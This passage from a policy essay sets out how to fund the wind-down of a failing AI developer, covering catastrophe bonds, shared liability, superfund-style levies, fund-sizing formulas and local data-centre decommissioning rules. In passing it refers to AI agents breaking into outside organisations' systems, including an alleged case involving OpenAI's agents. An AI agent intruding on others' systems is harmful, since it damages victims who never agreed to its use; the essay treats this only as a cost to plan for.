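The amounts are also modest. AI Frontiers assumes that investors expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and want four to six times that on top, so the developer would pay them 10 to 14 percent a year. If five leading developers each paid $10m a year, they could support $350m to $500m of cover. AI Frontiers thinks this could reach $3bn to $5bn within years, but it concedes that investors have reason to be cautious, because an AI disaster would probably also drag down technology shares and many investors would lose money on both.

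A rich developer might do better to set aside its own money. Catastrophe bond investors would charge $10m to $14m a year for $100m of cover. Locking up $100m in cash would cost $8m a year, made up of $6m at the invented rates used earlier for a coal mine and $2m in expected losses. The developer would also have a stronger reason to be careful, because its own money would be at stake. Catastrophe bonds make more sense for a developer that can't spare $100m. But that developer may also stop paying the interest, so the bond's terms would have to keep the cover in force, perhaps by collecting several years' interest in advance.

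#### Making developers answer for more of the harm

Law professor Gabriel Weil proposes holding developers strictly liable for harm from dangerous AI systems and requiring them to carry insurance. He would also let courts award punitive damages after smaller incidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose a break-in does $1m of damage, but the same conduct had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50bn of harm. The expected harm from that risk is $50m, so the developer might owe about $51m once the actual damage is added. Weil's own formula is more complicated, but the aim is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they still exist.

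This approach suits incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the immediate damage may have been small compared with what the models could have done elsewhere. It works less well when a company is closing down. A court might need years to reach a judgment, and California does not let insurers pay punitive damages, so the punitive part of the award would be another claim against a company with no assets left. The approach also works only if warning incidents come before the catastrophe and courts can estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance with some confidence.

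Friedman's shared residual liability would make the other frontier developers cover any damages that one of them owes but can't pay. If a startup caused $10bn of harm and could pay $2bn, four rivals sharing equally would owe $2bn each. Nobody has to set aside money in advance, and each developer has a reason to watch how the others behave. US nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act. If an accident costs more than the owner's insurance covers, every reactor owner contributes up to a fixed amount.

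In practice, the largest technology companies would be backing the startups, because only they could absorb such a bill. They would object, with some justice, to paying for a competitor they cannot control. But many of them invest in the startups or sell them computing power, so they could require safer practices as a condition of doing business. They could also use that leverage to crush a rival, so competition authorities would have to watch for it. A cap on each company's contribution, as in the nuclear scheme, would stop one failure from bankrupting the other companies.

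#### Collecting from the whole industry

A guarantee scheme would resemble deposit insurance. Developers would pay regular premiums, and when one failed, the scheme would pay that developer's victims up to a cap and take over their claims against the estate. If the fund ran low, the surviving members would pay an extra fee. The US deposit insurer charged larger banks such a fee after the 2023 bank failures to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors.

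Working out what each person is owed would be harder than it is after a bank failure. A bank's records show how much each depositor had, but a victim of a break-in has to prove what the agent did and what it cost, perhaps with logs that only the failed developer kept. The scheme would need investigators as well as money, and payments could take much longer than the few days that bank customers expect.

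An AI superfund would be named after the programme Congress created in 1980 to clean up toxic waste sites. That programme can pay for urgent work first and bill the responsible companies afterwards. An AI version would be most useful when nobody knows whose model caused the damage, or when an anonymous user caused it with downloaded weights. To illustrate with invented figures, a 0.1 percent levy on $100bn of annual industry sales would raise $100m a year, enough to fund a standing response team but not to cover a large disaster.

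Such funding can also lapse. The original Superfund depended largely on taxes on oil and chemical companies, which Congress let expire at the end of 1995 and began to restore only in 2021. In between, general taxpayers had to pay more of the cost. A flat AI levy, like West Virginia's coal levy, would also do nothing to reward careful companies.

Trout proposes that the government cover the losses that private insurers cannot. Every frontier developer would have to pay a fee based on its risk. Since there is no record of such disasters, the government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers' staff, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. The fees could help pay for safety research.

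A fee set at the right level would give developers a reason to be careful about disasters large enough to bankrupt them. But the fees would be based on experts' opinions about events that have never happened, and politicians would face pressure to keep the fees low. The US flood insurance programme charged many homeowners too little for their risk and ran up so much debt that Congress cancelled $16bn of it in 2017. If an AI scheme also charged too little, taxpayers would subsidise the riskiest developers.

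### Dividing the bill

A wind-down fund is best suited to the emergency response. It can pay for a final search of the logs, a small team to warn victims and cancel stolen credentials, and someone to answer questions from newly discovered victims after the company has closed. The trustee should be able to spend this money as soon as a credible report arrives, because waiting for a court to decide who was at fault would let the damage spread. The fund could also buy the tail cover. Its emergency budget would need a limit, and a superfund or the government's cyber agencies would have to take over if an incident spread to thousands of organisations.

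It is harder to decide whether the fund or insurance should pay for restoration. The cost of rebuilding one victim's systems has a practical limit, but nobody can say in advance how many victims there will be. Larger organisations may have their own cyber insurance, and their insurers can later seek repayment from the developer's insurer. A fund could reasonably offer small fixed grants to victims without insurance, such as a volunteer-run code library, and leave larger repairs to the developer's liability policy.

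The wind-down fund should not pay compensation. Suppose a developer leaves $60m for run-off and emergency work, and an incident produces $500m of claims. If claimants could claim against the fund, they would collect 12 cents on the dollar, and hospitals that still depended on the model would suddenly lose access to it. Liability insurance with tail cover should pay these claims up to its limit. For losses above that, capped contributions from other frontier developers look more promising than investor bonds, because they can raise more money and don't expire on a fixed date.

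No private arrangement would survive a disaster large enough to bankrupt the leading developers at once. The government would pay for much of those losses whether or not it had agreed to, so it has good reason to charge developers for the risk beforehand, even if the first fees are little better than guesses.

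## Which AI wind-down costs can be priced

A regulator that requires a wind-down fund has to decide how large the fund must be. It can price much of the work by looking up what suppliers charge, and it can estimate a range for some other costs from similar jobs elsewhere. It can only guess at the cost of the worst outcomes.

| Cost | Basis for a figure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computing during the run-off | Market price | Companies rent chips by the hour |
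| Staff | Market price | Salaries and retention bonuses are familiar costs |
| Storage of weights and logs | Market price | Cloud companies publish their rates |
| Notices, data export and deletion | Market price | The work is routine and mostly labour |
| Claims administration | Market price | Specialist firms compete for it |
| Incident response | Comparable cases | Data breaches show the cost per victim, but not how many victims there will be |
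| Customer migration | Comparable cases | Engineers' time has a price, but customers' needs vary widely |
| Recall of copied weights | None | No amount of money would reliably achieve it |
| Lost skills | None | Few customers measure what their staff could do before |
| Mass harm | None | There is no record to learn from and no upper limit |

### Costs with a market price

Computing will often be the largest cost of a run-off. In mid-October 2026, Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to run AI models, rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual rentals, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. Running a service on 10,000 of these chips for 30 days would therefore cost $19.7m at the index price and $25.4m at the advertised price.

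The higher price is safer for a wind-down estimate because a company near bankruptcy has little time to bargain, and its suppliers may want cash in advance. Coal regulators make a similar assumption when they estimate cleanup costs at a contractor's rates instead of the mining company's own.

An estimate also needs a date and a type of chip. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the rental price of Nvidia's newer B200 rose 4.7 percent in a week to reach $9.52 an hour in late November, while the price of the more expensive B300 fell 5.7 percent.

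Character.AI's costs give a rough check on what a real run-off might need. From January through August 2026, the company spent $56.1m on computing and $19.7m on salaries and benefits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which summarises 404 Media's reporting on the chief executive's court declaration. That is about $7.0m and $2.5m a month. Three more months at this rate would have cost $28m, or about $16m if the company had cut computing to 40 percent of its usual level and kept all its staff. Lawyers, notices and custody of the weights would have been extra.

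Staff cost more than their ordinary salaries during a closure, because a fund also has to cover bonuses for staying. Many of Character.AI's employees quit because they had begun to doubt the company's future. If 100 people cost $24,000 a month each, six months of pay comes to $14.4m, and a 25 percent retention bonus raises the total to $18m.

The cost of notifying users depends almost entirely on the method, so a regulator has to choose the method before anyone can estimate the cost. At the rate assumed earlier, emailing Character.AI's 163 million current and past users would cost $163,000, whereas sending them letters at $1 each would cost $163m.

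Exporting and deleting data costs more in labour than in computing, because people must find every copy, set aside the records that courts need, and check that the rest has been deleted. *Amazon S3*, AWS's price page for cloud storage, gives an example in which sending data from Ireland to the internet costs $0.09 per gigabyte. At that rate, the bill would be $180,000 if 20 million users each downloaded 100 megabytes. Amazon doesn't charge for deletion requests.

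Claims administration also has an established market. Delaware's bankruptcy court requires a company with more than 200 parties on its creditor list to hire an agent to send notices and track claims. Character.AI uses a firm called Stretto, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. A developer can ask such firms for a quote, but it first has to know who may claim, because refunding millions of subscribers could be a far larger job than handling claims from a few hundred suppliers.

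### Storing a model's weights for thirty years

People who want developers to preserve old models have estimated that keeping one for thirty years costs about $10,000. The table assumes that the weights and the software needed to run them take up 5,000 gigabytes, and that prices never change. It uses Amazon's September 2026 storage prices for its Virginia data centres and its charges for copying and checking files.

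| | Archive storage | Standard storage |
|---|---|---|
| Price per gigabyte per month | $0.00099 | $0.023 |
| Two copies for thirty years | $3,564 | $82,800 |
| Sending one copy to another region | $100 | $100 |
| Checking both copies for corruption every year | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| **Total** | **$4,864** | **$84,100** |

$10,000 is a fair estimate for an archive, even with some allowance for Amazon's retrieval fees, but it is far too low if the copies have to be available immediately. Both totals are tiny compared with the cost of running a model. At $2.74 per chip per hour, $10,000 would run the 10,000-chip service for about 22 minutes.

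This difference explains why a company can promise to keep every model's weights and still retire the models. Anthropic calls its promise to preserve weights "a small and low-cost first step". It retires models because the cost of keeping them available to the public rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

The $10,000 covers disk space but not security. A custodian has to control who can open the files, watch for intruders, replace staff who leave, and let an outsider audit its security. If half of a security engineer's time costs $150,000 a year and an annual audit costs $50,000 (both figures are invented), custody costs $200,000 a year. Over thirty years that is $6m, or 600 times the $10,000 for storage. But one custodian could guard 20 models, which would cut the cost to $300,000 per model.

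The custodian can also regularly publish a short cryptographic proof that it still has the file. Anyone can check the proof against a fingerprint taken when the file went into storage, without seeing the weights. An auditor would have to confirm at the start that the file was the real model. These proofs are a cheap way to catch a custodian that has lost or deleted the weights, but they can't show whether a thief has copied the file.

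### Costs that comparable cases can limit

Data breaches are the closest well-documented comparison for a break-in by an AI agent. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average worldwide cost of a breach at $4.99m, up 12 percent in a year. The study covered 602 breaches, and the American average was $11.5m, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

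A regulator shouldn't put the whole $4.99m average cost of a data breach into a fund for emergency response, because part of it is lost business, which is a matter for compensation. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes about $3.18m of the average to detecting and escalating the breach and to lost business, such as customers who leave. But the average covers every kind of breach, and an AI agent that corrupts a company's records could leave more to repair than a thief who copies them.

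The number of victims is harder to estimate. At IBM's worldwide average cost per victim, four victims would cost about $20m and 40 would cost about $200m. Forty is plausible, since OpenAI allegedly had to warn dozens of organisations about its agents. If all the victims were American, $200m would cover only 17.

Breach records also suggest that the trustee should keep the response budget for at least a year after the last agent stops. The organisations in IBM's study took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. If an agent broke into a company on the last day of a six-month run-off, the victim might still be dealing with the breach eight months after the developer closed.

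Early warnings may also save money. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65m on average, compared with $4.32m for shorter ones. Complicated breaches probably last longer anyway, so speed may not explain the whole $1.33m difference. But a warning from the developer's staff would cost very little by comparison.

Customer migration has no similar published averages, but a regulator can still limit the cost by deciding how much help each critical customer gets. Suppose 20 of the closing company's 100 staff spend six months helping customers move. They could give each of 120 customers one month of an engineer's time. With the retention bonus, that costs $30,000 per customer, which is already included in the $18m for staff.

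Some hospitals and banks would need far more than a month of help. The developer could improve its estimate by recording how long customers take to move, and what help they ask for, whenever it retires an old model. Those moves will usually be easier than moving during a real closure.

### Costs with no defensible figure

Annual figures on cloud prices and breach costs can't be used to estimate the cost of recalling model weights that other people have copied. Computer scientists Bengio and Hadfield-Menell warn that open-weight models can "spread irreversibly". A fund could pay someone, say, $500,000 to search for stolen copies and send removal requests for a year, but even ten times that amount might not recover every copy.

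A developer can't easily price the skills its customers have lost. A hospital can get a price for retraining 50 doctors to write summaries without a model, but the developer can't know how many of its customers have lost such skills, or how much of the loss came from its model rather than from staff turnover.

The expected cost of mass harm depends on a probability that nobody knows and that accounting cannot determine. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a developer has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that costly, the expected cost is $16m. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it is $1.6bn.

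These costs remain even if the fund leaves them out. A regulator should list them beside the estimate, so that nobody assumes a fully funded wind-down covers them, and should deal with them through security rules and liability.

### A formula for the fund

The fund has to cover the planned costs, a margin for error, and an allowance for incident response:

*F = (C + S + D + A + K) · (1 + m) + R*

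Here *C* is computing during the run-off, *S* is staff, *D* is data and notices, *A* is administration and *K* is custody of the weights. The contingency percentage is *m*, and *R* is the response cost at whatever percentile the regulator chooses, such as P70.

A hypothetical service spends $20m a month on computing. When it starts to close, its use falls to 80 percent of the normal level in the first month, then to 60, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent in the next five. The average is 40 percent, so six months of computing costs $48m.

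| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing, $20m × 40% × 6 months | $48m |
| Staff | $18m |
| Data and notices | $5m |
| Administration | $4m |
| Custody, five years | $1m |
| **Planned work** | **$76m** |
| Contingency, 25% | $19m |
| **Planned work with contingency** | **$95m** |
| Incident response at P70 | $20m |
| **Fund** | **$115m** |

The 25 percent contingency is itself a guess, and it could fall as companies report their actual spending.

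The assumption about computing affects the size of the fund more than most of the smaller items combined. If customers leave slowly and average use is 50 percent instead of 40, the fund has to grow by $15m. If the cloud contract makes the developer pay for its full capacity regardless of use, computing costs $120m and the fund has to be $205m. The developer should therefore negotiate a right to reduce its capacity before the regulator accepts the lower figure.

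The trustee can't release the money in six equal payments, because $28m of the $48m for computing is needed in the first two months.

### How the percentile changes the answer

Suppose experts give this service a 60 percent chance of closing without any response costs, a 30 percent chance of a $20m response, and a 10 percent chance of a $200m response. The average cost is

*0.6 · $0 + 0.3 · $20m + 0.1 · $200m = $26m*

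The response to a closure would cost nothing, $20m or $200m, so no single closure would cost $26m. The percentile determines which of the three amounts goes into the fund.

| Response allowance | Allowance | Total fund | Chance of a response shortfall | Average shortfall across all closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | $0 | $95m | 40% | $26m |
| P70 | $20m | $115m | 10% | $18m |
| Average cost | $26m | $121m | 10% | $17.4m |
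| P95 | $200m | $295m | 0% | $0 |

P50 is a poor choice here because it sets aside nothing for an event with a 40 percent chance of happening. P70 adds $20m and covers three-quarters of the closures in which something goes wrong. P95 adds another $180m, which nine in ten closures would not need. Insurance or an industry pool would be a better source for that $180m than cash from each developer.

The P70 figure is less precise than it sounds because here it comes from guesses, not records of finished jobs, and a modest change in one guess can change the result greatly. If the experts raised the chance of a closure without response costs from 60 to 71 percent, the P70 allowance would drop from $20m to nothing, so a developer would have a strong reason to argue for the higher percentage.

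The amount can also jump between adjacent percentiles. In this example, it is $20m at both P61 and P90 but $200m at P91. A regulator should therefore publish the scenarios and their probabilities along with the percentile, and set a minimum response allowance that applies even when the amount at the chosen percentile is zero.

### How often to review the fund

If the service became more popular and its computing needs doubled before the next review, computing for a six-month run-off would cost $96m instead of $48m. The cost of planned work would rise to $124m, or $155m with contingency, and the response allowance would bring the total to $175m. The $115m fund would cover 66 percent of that.

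Even if every other estimate were exactly right and the trustee spent the whole $19m contingency on servers, the fund would still be $29m short.

If computing needs double every year and nothing else changes, the required fund after *t* years, in millions of dollars, is

*60 · 2^t + 55*

The 60 is today's computing with its contingency, and the 55 is everything else.

| Time since the last review | Fund needed | Share covered by $115m |
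|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $126m | 91% |
| 6 months | $140m | 82% |
| 1 year | $175m | 66% |
| 2 years | $295m | 39% |
| 5 years | $1,975m | 6% |

The Bureau of Land Management allows up to five years between reviews of oil and gas bonds. If AI wind-down funds followed the same schedule, the choice between P50 and P70 would matter little, because raising the percentile adds $20m while one year of growth adds $60m to the amount needed. For a fast-growing service, a P50 estimate from last month could protect users better than a P70 estimate from two years ago.

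Computing costs can also fall. Character.AI spent $13.8m a month on computing in 2024, $10m a month in 2025 and about $7m a month in the first eight months of 2026, after moving to cheaper chips and open-weight models. A computing allowance based on its 2024 spending would have been nearly twice what it needed in 2026. Regular reviews would have returned the excess to the company, which was short of money.

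Because a calendar alone is a crude way to time these reviews, the regulator could also require a new estimate whenever the developer's monthly computing bill rises 20 percent above the figure used in the last one. In this example, that would keep the fund above 90 percent of the amount needed, provided the developer could top it up promptly.

Another option is for the developer to deposit enough at the start to cover the need expected at the next review. If reviews are annual and computing is expected to double between them, the first deposit would be $175m instead of $115m. If tying up cash costs 6 percent a year, the rate used earlier for a coal mine, the extra $60m would cost at most $3.6m a year. That would be expensive for a small company, but nobody would have to ask the company for $60m when it may already be in trouble.

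### Salvage value and continuing revenue

A developer will probably argue that it doesn't need $115m, because customers will keep paying during the run-off and someone will buy the weights afterwards. If it normally earned $25m a month and revenue fell in line with use, it would still take in $60m over the six months, more than half of the fund.

Companies usually fail after their revenue falls short of expectations. Bot Mutiny reports that Character.AI's revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3m a month, while PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) says it exceeded that amount. Subscriptions brought in less than $1m in some months. By August the company was losing $8m to $9m a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without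 its legal problems.

Announcing a closure makes revenue even less reliable. Customers who are about to leave won't renew annual plans, and some will demand refunds. Lenders may have a claim on any revenue the company does collect. If the regulator reduced the fund by the expected $60m in revenue and only $20m arrived, the trustee would have $75m for a wind-down that costs $115m.

Salvage value has similar problems. Baker Donelson notes in its alert on AI bankruptcies that weights and training data can be hard to characterise as assets. A safe buyer may also pay less than the highest bidder, and destroyed weights bring in nothing.

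Even a good sale may not pay for the wind-down, because a bankrupt company often borrows to keep operating and the new lender wants to be repaid first. Bondoro's *BioXcel Therapeutics* describes such a loan to a drug company, which had to repay it from the proceeds of any asset sale but could keep an amount set by an agreed wind-down budget. An AI developer might negotiate a similar exception, but it would be bargaining with lenders when it urgently needed their money.

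The money from a sale would also arrive late. If the sale took 80 days to close, as Character.AI expects its own sale to, the trustee in the worked example would have spent well over half the computing budget by then.

A regulator could reasonably give no credit for salvage, and credit revenue only once the money is in the trust. If this proves too cautious, the trustee can return the surplus. Locking up an unnecessary $50m for a year costs the developer about $3m at the same 6 percent rate, whereas a $50m shortfall could force the service to close halfway through the run-off.

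## How a wind-down requirement for AI could be written, and the objections to it

Some American local governments already require money for dismantling the data centres where AI models run, which is the closest existing practice to a wind-down fund for AI. Neuman (2026), in *Who will clean up when AI data centers become obsolete?*, reports that communities and experts worry about who will pay to tear these buildings down if new technology makes them obsolete or the developers go bankrupt.

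### What data-centre rules secure

Susquehanna County, in rural Pennsylvania, passed its first data-centre rules in December 2025, before anyone had proposed building one there, according to WVIA (2025). The current version, *Ordinance No. 2026-03* (2026), took effect on April 8, 2026. It requires an owner to clear out a data centre within twelve months of the end of its useful life, which the county presumes has ended once the building has stood unused for twelve months. If the owner doesn't do the work, the landowner has six months to do it before the county can step in. The county could therefore ordinarily have to wait 30 months after the servers stop before it can act.

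The owner must post a bond or other security before construction begins, equal to the estimated cost of the work, minus the salvage value of the equipment, plus 10 percent. But the engineer's first estimate isn't due until after the first year of operation, so it is unclear how the county would set the first bond. Later estimates are due every five years. The clause on owner default also cites the ordinance's lighting rules by mistake, which could give a surety an excuse to dispute a claim.

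Marana, a town in Arizona, adopted somewhat stricter terms on October 20, 2026. Tucson Daily Brief's *Marana tightens data center noise rules and adds decommissioning bonds* (2026) reports that the security must include a 15 percent contingency and that the duty passes to new owners, including lenders who foreclose. But town staff acknowledged that the duty to dismantle begins only when an operator abandons the whole site, so it could keep one building running and leave the others idle.

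Other places are taking similar steps. Montour County, also in Pennsylvania, kept requirements for a closure plan and bond in its final ordinance after Amazon had proposed changes to the draft, according to PA Environment Daily (2026). Franklin County's *Data Center Ordinance* is a model for towns that includes financial security. Nobody knows how well these measures work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a review of 42 local measures, found that several interviewees could not name one data centre that had closed or been formally decommissioned.

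On July 9, 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved special terms for data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio, partly to protect other electricity customers (PUCO, 2025). A large data centre may need new power lines, and if it closes early, those customers could end up paying for them.

The terms apply to new demand above 25 megawatts. According to *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*, a summary by the law firm Vorys, a customer pays for up to 85 percent of the capacity it has reserved even if it uses less. It must commit for at least eight years after a start-up period of up to four years. It must also post more collateral unless it has credit ratings of A- and A3 and holds cash worth over ten times the amount required.

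A customer that leaves early owes an exit fee of three years' minimum charges. For a hypothetical customer whose reserved capacity would cost $1m a month at the full rate, the minimum charge is $850,000 a month and the exit fee is $30.6m. Customers can't leave this way until five years after the start-up period. The shortest contract would then have only three years left, so leaving it would cost as much as staying and paying the minimum. The fee might keep a healthy company from leaving, but a bankrupt one would add it to its other debts, and the utility could be sure of recovering only the collateral.

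Michigan may link the two kinds of rule. MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 6142* (2026) describes a bill that would require a data centre to have an approved closure plan and financial assurance before signing a utility contract. The bill depends on related bills passing, and it does not appear to have become law by early December.

None of these rules would pay to keep a model running while its users moved elsewhere. Many AI developers also rent their servers, so a developer could collapse while the building stayed open with another tenant, and the duty to dismantle it would not arise. Even if the building closed, the closure terms in Susquehanna County cover cabling, electrical parts and hazardous materials but don't mention the data on the drives. Deducting salvage value assumes the equipment will be sold, and some of those drives could hold model weights or users' chats.

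### The parts of an AI rule

The law firm Taft is wary of closure bonds for ordinary buildings, but its *Decommissioning Security for Data Centers and Other Commercial Development* lists what any rule requiring them has to settle, including how to calculate and update the amount, what happens on a sale or default, and when to release the money. An AI rule also has to settle who is covered and when the duty starts.

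| Part of the rule | Main options | Earlier failure to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Each model, each product or the whole company | One bond for any number of wells |
| When the duty starts | Large training run, internal use or release | Break-ins during testing |
| What triggers payment | Bankruptcy, unpaid bills, low cash, closure or a government order | Owners who kept wells barely running to put off plugging them |
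| Who holds and spends the money | Developer, trustee, regulator or industry body | Regulators who were afraid to claim a bond |
| When the amount changes | Fixed dates or growth in use | Minimum bonds that stayed the same for over 60 years |
| What happens on a sale | Seller's fund, buyer's fund or both | Old wells sold to companies that could not plug them |
| When the money goes back | On closing or in stages | Victims who appear after the developer has gone |

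### Who is covered

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should apply to companies rather than models. Most proposals to regulate models cover only those trained with more than a certain amount of computation. This threshold can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, could beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the usual threshold. Training computation is also hard to measure, because lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to produce artificial training data. Some dangers, such as careless vetting of staff, come from the company and would exist whatever model it had trained.

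The argument is even stronger for a wind-down duty, because the company is what goes bankrupt, employs the staff, signs the cloud contracts and owes the debts. The size of the fund should still depend on the services the company runs, because a single sum per company would repeat the mistake of the statewide well bond.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover a developer that spent more than $1bn on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's plan for a federal law, would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100m on training in the past year. Both thresholds are meant to cover the companies most likely to build something dangerous, but those are often not the companies most likely to run out of money. Character.AI,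 which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, had spent about $76m on computing and staff in the first eight months of the year, according to Bot Mutiny. A company of that size that built its product on another company's frontier model would probably meet neither threshold.

A wind-down rule therefore needs a second criterion for coverage. It could also apply to any company whose product runs on a frontier model and has, say, five million monthly users or a hospital that depends on it. The exact number matters less than counting the people a closure would affect.

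A developer's wind-down duty should also continue until the regulator has released the fund. Suppose a developer spends $1.2bn on research in 2027, runs short of money and spends $600m in each of the next two years. The sample law would stop covering it in 2029, even if millions of people still used its models.

A developer might also split its spending among several subsidiaries to keep each one below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such tricks would be easy to spot in an industry with so few leading firms.

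### When the duty starts

Starting the requirement at release would be simplest, but it would miss the break-ins that happened during testing. ARI would also apply its safety rules to internal use, since a model can become dangerous before the public sees it. Starting the requirement at training would be safest, though a model in training has no users to move.

The developer could post the money in stages. In the worked estimate of $115m, custody of the weights and incident response came to about $21m, including the contingency. The developer would post that amount, plus the cost of a few staff, before it first tested a model that could do serious harm outside the company. It would post the rest before release.

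The wind-down duty should not start when a developer discovers a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. Spending, computing and access to outside systems are cruder triggers, but a developer can't avoid them by skipping a test.

Michigan's bill suggests a way to enforce the starting date. The bill would require a data centre to have financial assurance before signing a utility contract. A wind-down rule could similarly require cloud companies to see proof of a wind-down fund before selling a covered developer more than a set amount of computing, so that someone checks for the fund before the work begins.

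### Who can spend the money, and what starts payment

A bankruptcy filing is easy to recognise but comes too late, because the best engineers may have left by then. Better warning signs would be a cloud bill 15 days overdue, or too little cash outside the fund to cover three months of costs. Either could let an independent trustee inspect the accounts, stop new sign-ups and prepare notices to users. A second event, such as a missed payroll or the bankruptcy filing, would let the trustee start the full wind-down.

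Each service needs its own wind-down trigger. Otherwise a developer could copy the operator in Marana with one working building by keeping a model open to a few hundred customers after cutting off millions of others. The rule could treat a service as closing once the developer has withdrawn it from most of its users.

A wind-down triggered by a government order needs more care. Under ARI's plan, senior officials could order a dangerous model halted or recalled immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A full wind-down in that time could destroy a service that the court would have allowed to resume. The trustee should pay only for urgent help to users until the court has ruled.

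The trustee should also be able to spend on tasks in the approved plan without waiting for the regulator to declare a default. The regulator would get notice and could object, as the NRC can with withdrawals from reactor funds. Officials would then have to act only to stop the spending, whereas in West Virginia they had to act to get the bond money and were afraid of the consequences. The developer would need a quick appeal to a judge, since a false alarm could drive away its customers.

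Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers* suggests the more drastic option of a state taking over abandoned data centres and perhaps running AI on them itself. A public operator might be a reasonable last resort for a service that hospitals depend on, but it would still need the weights, the licences and people who knew the system.

### Review, sale and release

The developer would have to submit a new estimate every year, or sooner if its monthly computing bill rose by a fifth. ARI proposes that developers report to the government on how far they have automated their research, both every quarter and within four business days of a major change. If that system existed, developers could add their computing bill and the size of the fund to each report with little extra work.

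Susquehanna County holds the buyer in a sale to the "original monetary and operational" requirements. A buyer could argue that this wording keeps the required amount unchanged, so an AI rule should require a new cost estimate. The seller's fund would stay in place until the buyer had posted its own, and the seller and its parent company would remain liable for a few years if the buyer failed. A lender that seizes the model's weights should take on the duty to guard them, as a foreclosing lender in Marana takes on the duty to dismantle.

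The money could be returned as the work is done, as in the coal model. In the $115m example, the developer would get back any remaining run-off money once the last endpoint had closed and an auditor had confirmed that no agent still had access to a customer's systems. The $20m for incident response would be held for another year. Money for guarding the weights would go to the custodian.

### Bills and agreements that could carry the duty

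Congress could add a wind-down fund to any of three proposals before it, though none is known to include one. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The revised FRONTIER Act would be the easiest to amend because it already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which could include a wind-down plan, and to hire auditors. But the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor might confirm that a plan exists, but no one would have the power to reject a poor one.

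Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a better fit for the funding requirement. It would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government could withhold approval until the fund was in place, as coal regulators withhold permits until they have the bond. The act would need extra wording to cover testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to outsiders without being told to. The evaluators could watch a closure drill, but liability alone would not solve the judgment-proof problem.

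According to Transformer, none of the three would override stronger state laws, so a state could act first. A developer might argue that the state had singled it out unfairly. Columbia Law School expects a similar constitutional challenge to data-centre rules to fail, because courts usually accept an economic rule that has a rational link to a legitimate public purpose. A wind-down rule would probably pass the same test if the required fund matched real closing costs. Taft says local rules are easier to defend when they address a project's own effects than when they look like a way to raise revenue.

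The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, could include a wind-down plan more easily than a fund. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could include a register of model weights and a named successor to take charge of a shutdown. But the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are among those least likely to fail soon, and a voluntary promise offers little protection once a trustee in bankruptcy has taken over.

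The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission could reasonably ask a developer what would happen to its model weights if the company collapsed, but requiring developers to set aside money for a wind-down would probably take new legislation. The Act's great advantage is that it also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe.

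### Small developers and tied-up capital

A wind-down fund would cost a small developer more than a large one, and large developers might welcome that. If sureties charged what they did in Texas, a trusted company would pay about $2.3m a year for $115m of cover, and a risky start-up might pay $17.3m. If each spent $240m a year on computing, the $15m difference would equal about 6 percent of that. When Texas required bonds, many of the smallest oil companies left and larger ones took over their best wells.

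In Texas, the small companies had also caused most of the damage, so losing some of them did some good. That defence is much weaker for AI, because nobody has shown that small developers are more careless than big ones. A better defence is that the fund depends on the size of the service, so a start-up with few users would owe little or nothing. A fund might even help a start-up win business from a hospital that would otherwise worry about its supplier disappearing. But a mid-sized challenger would still pay more than its richest rivals for the same protection. The government could guarantee part of the challenger's fund for the first few years, at some risk to taxpayers.

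Developers would also rather spend the money on chips. Taft notes that cash deposits can hurt a project's financing and that letters of credit reduce how much a company can borrow. At the 6 percent rate used earlier, holding $115m in cash costs $6.9m a year, which is less than 3 percent of that $240m computing bill. The burden would be heavier for a growing company. If its computing doubled, it would have to add $60m to the fund in the same year that its computing costs rose by $240m. With a surety bond, the extra $60m of cover would cost between $1.2m and $9m a year.

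A bond requirement assumes that a surety will be willing to issue the bond. Taft points out that bonds are hard to price for obligations that may last decades. An AI bond could renew every year, with the NRC's safeguard against guarantees that lapse. Even so, sureties have no record of AI closures, and the first to issue these bonds may demand full collateral, which would make a bond more expensive than setting aside cash for some developers.

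### Moving abroad

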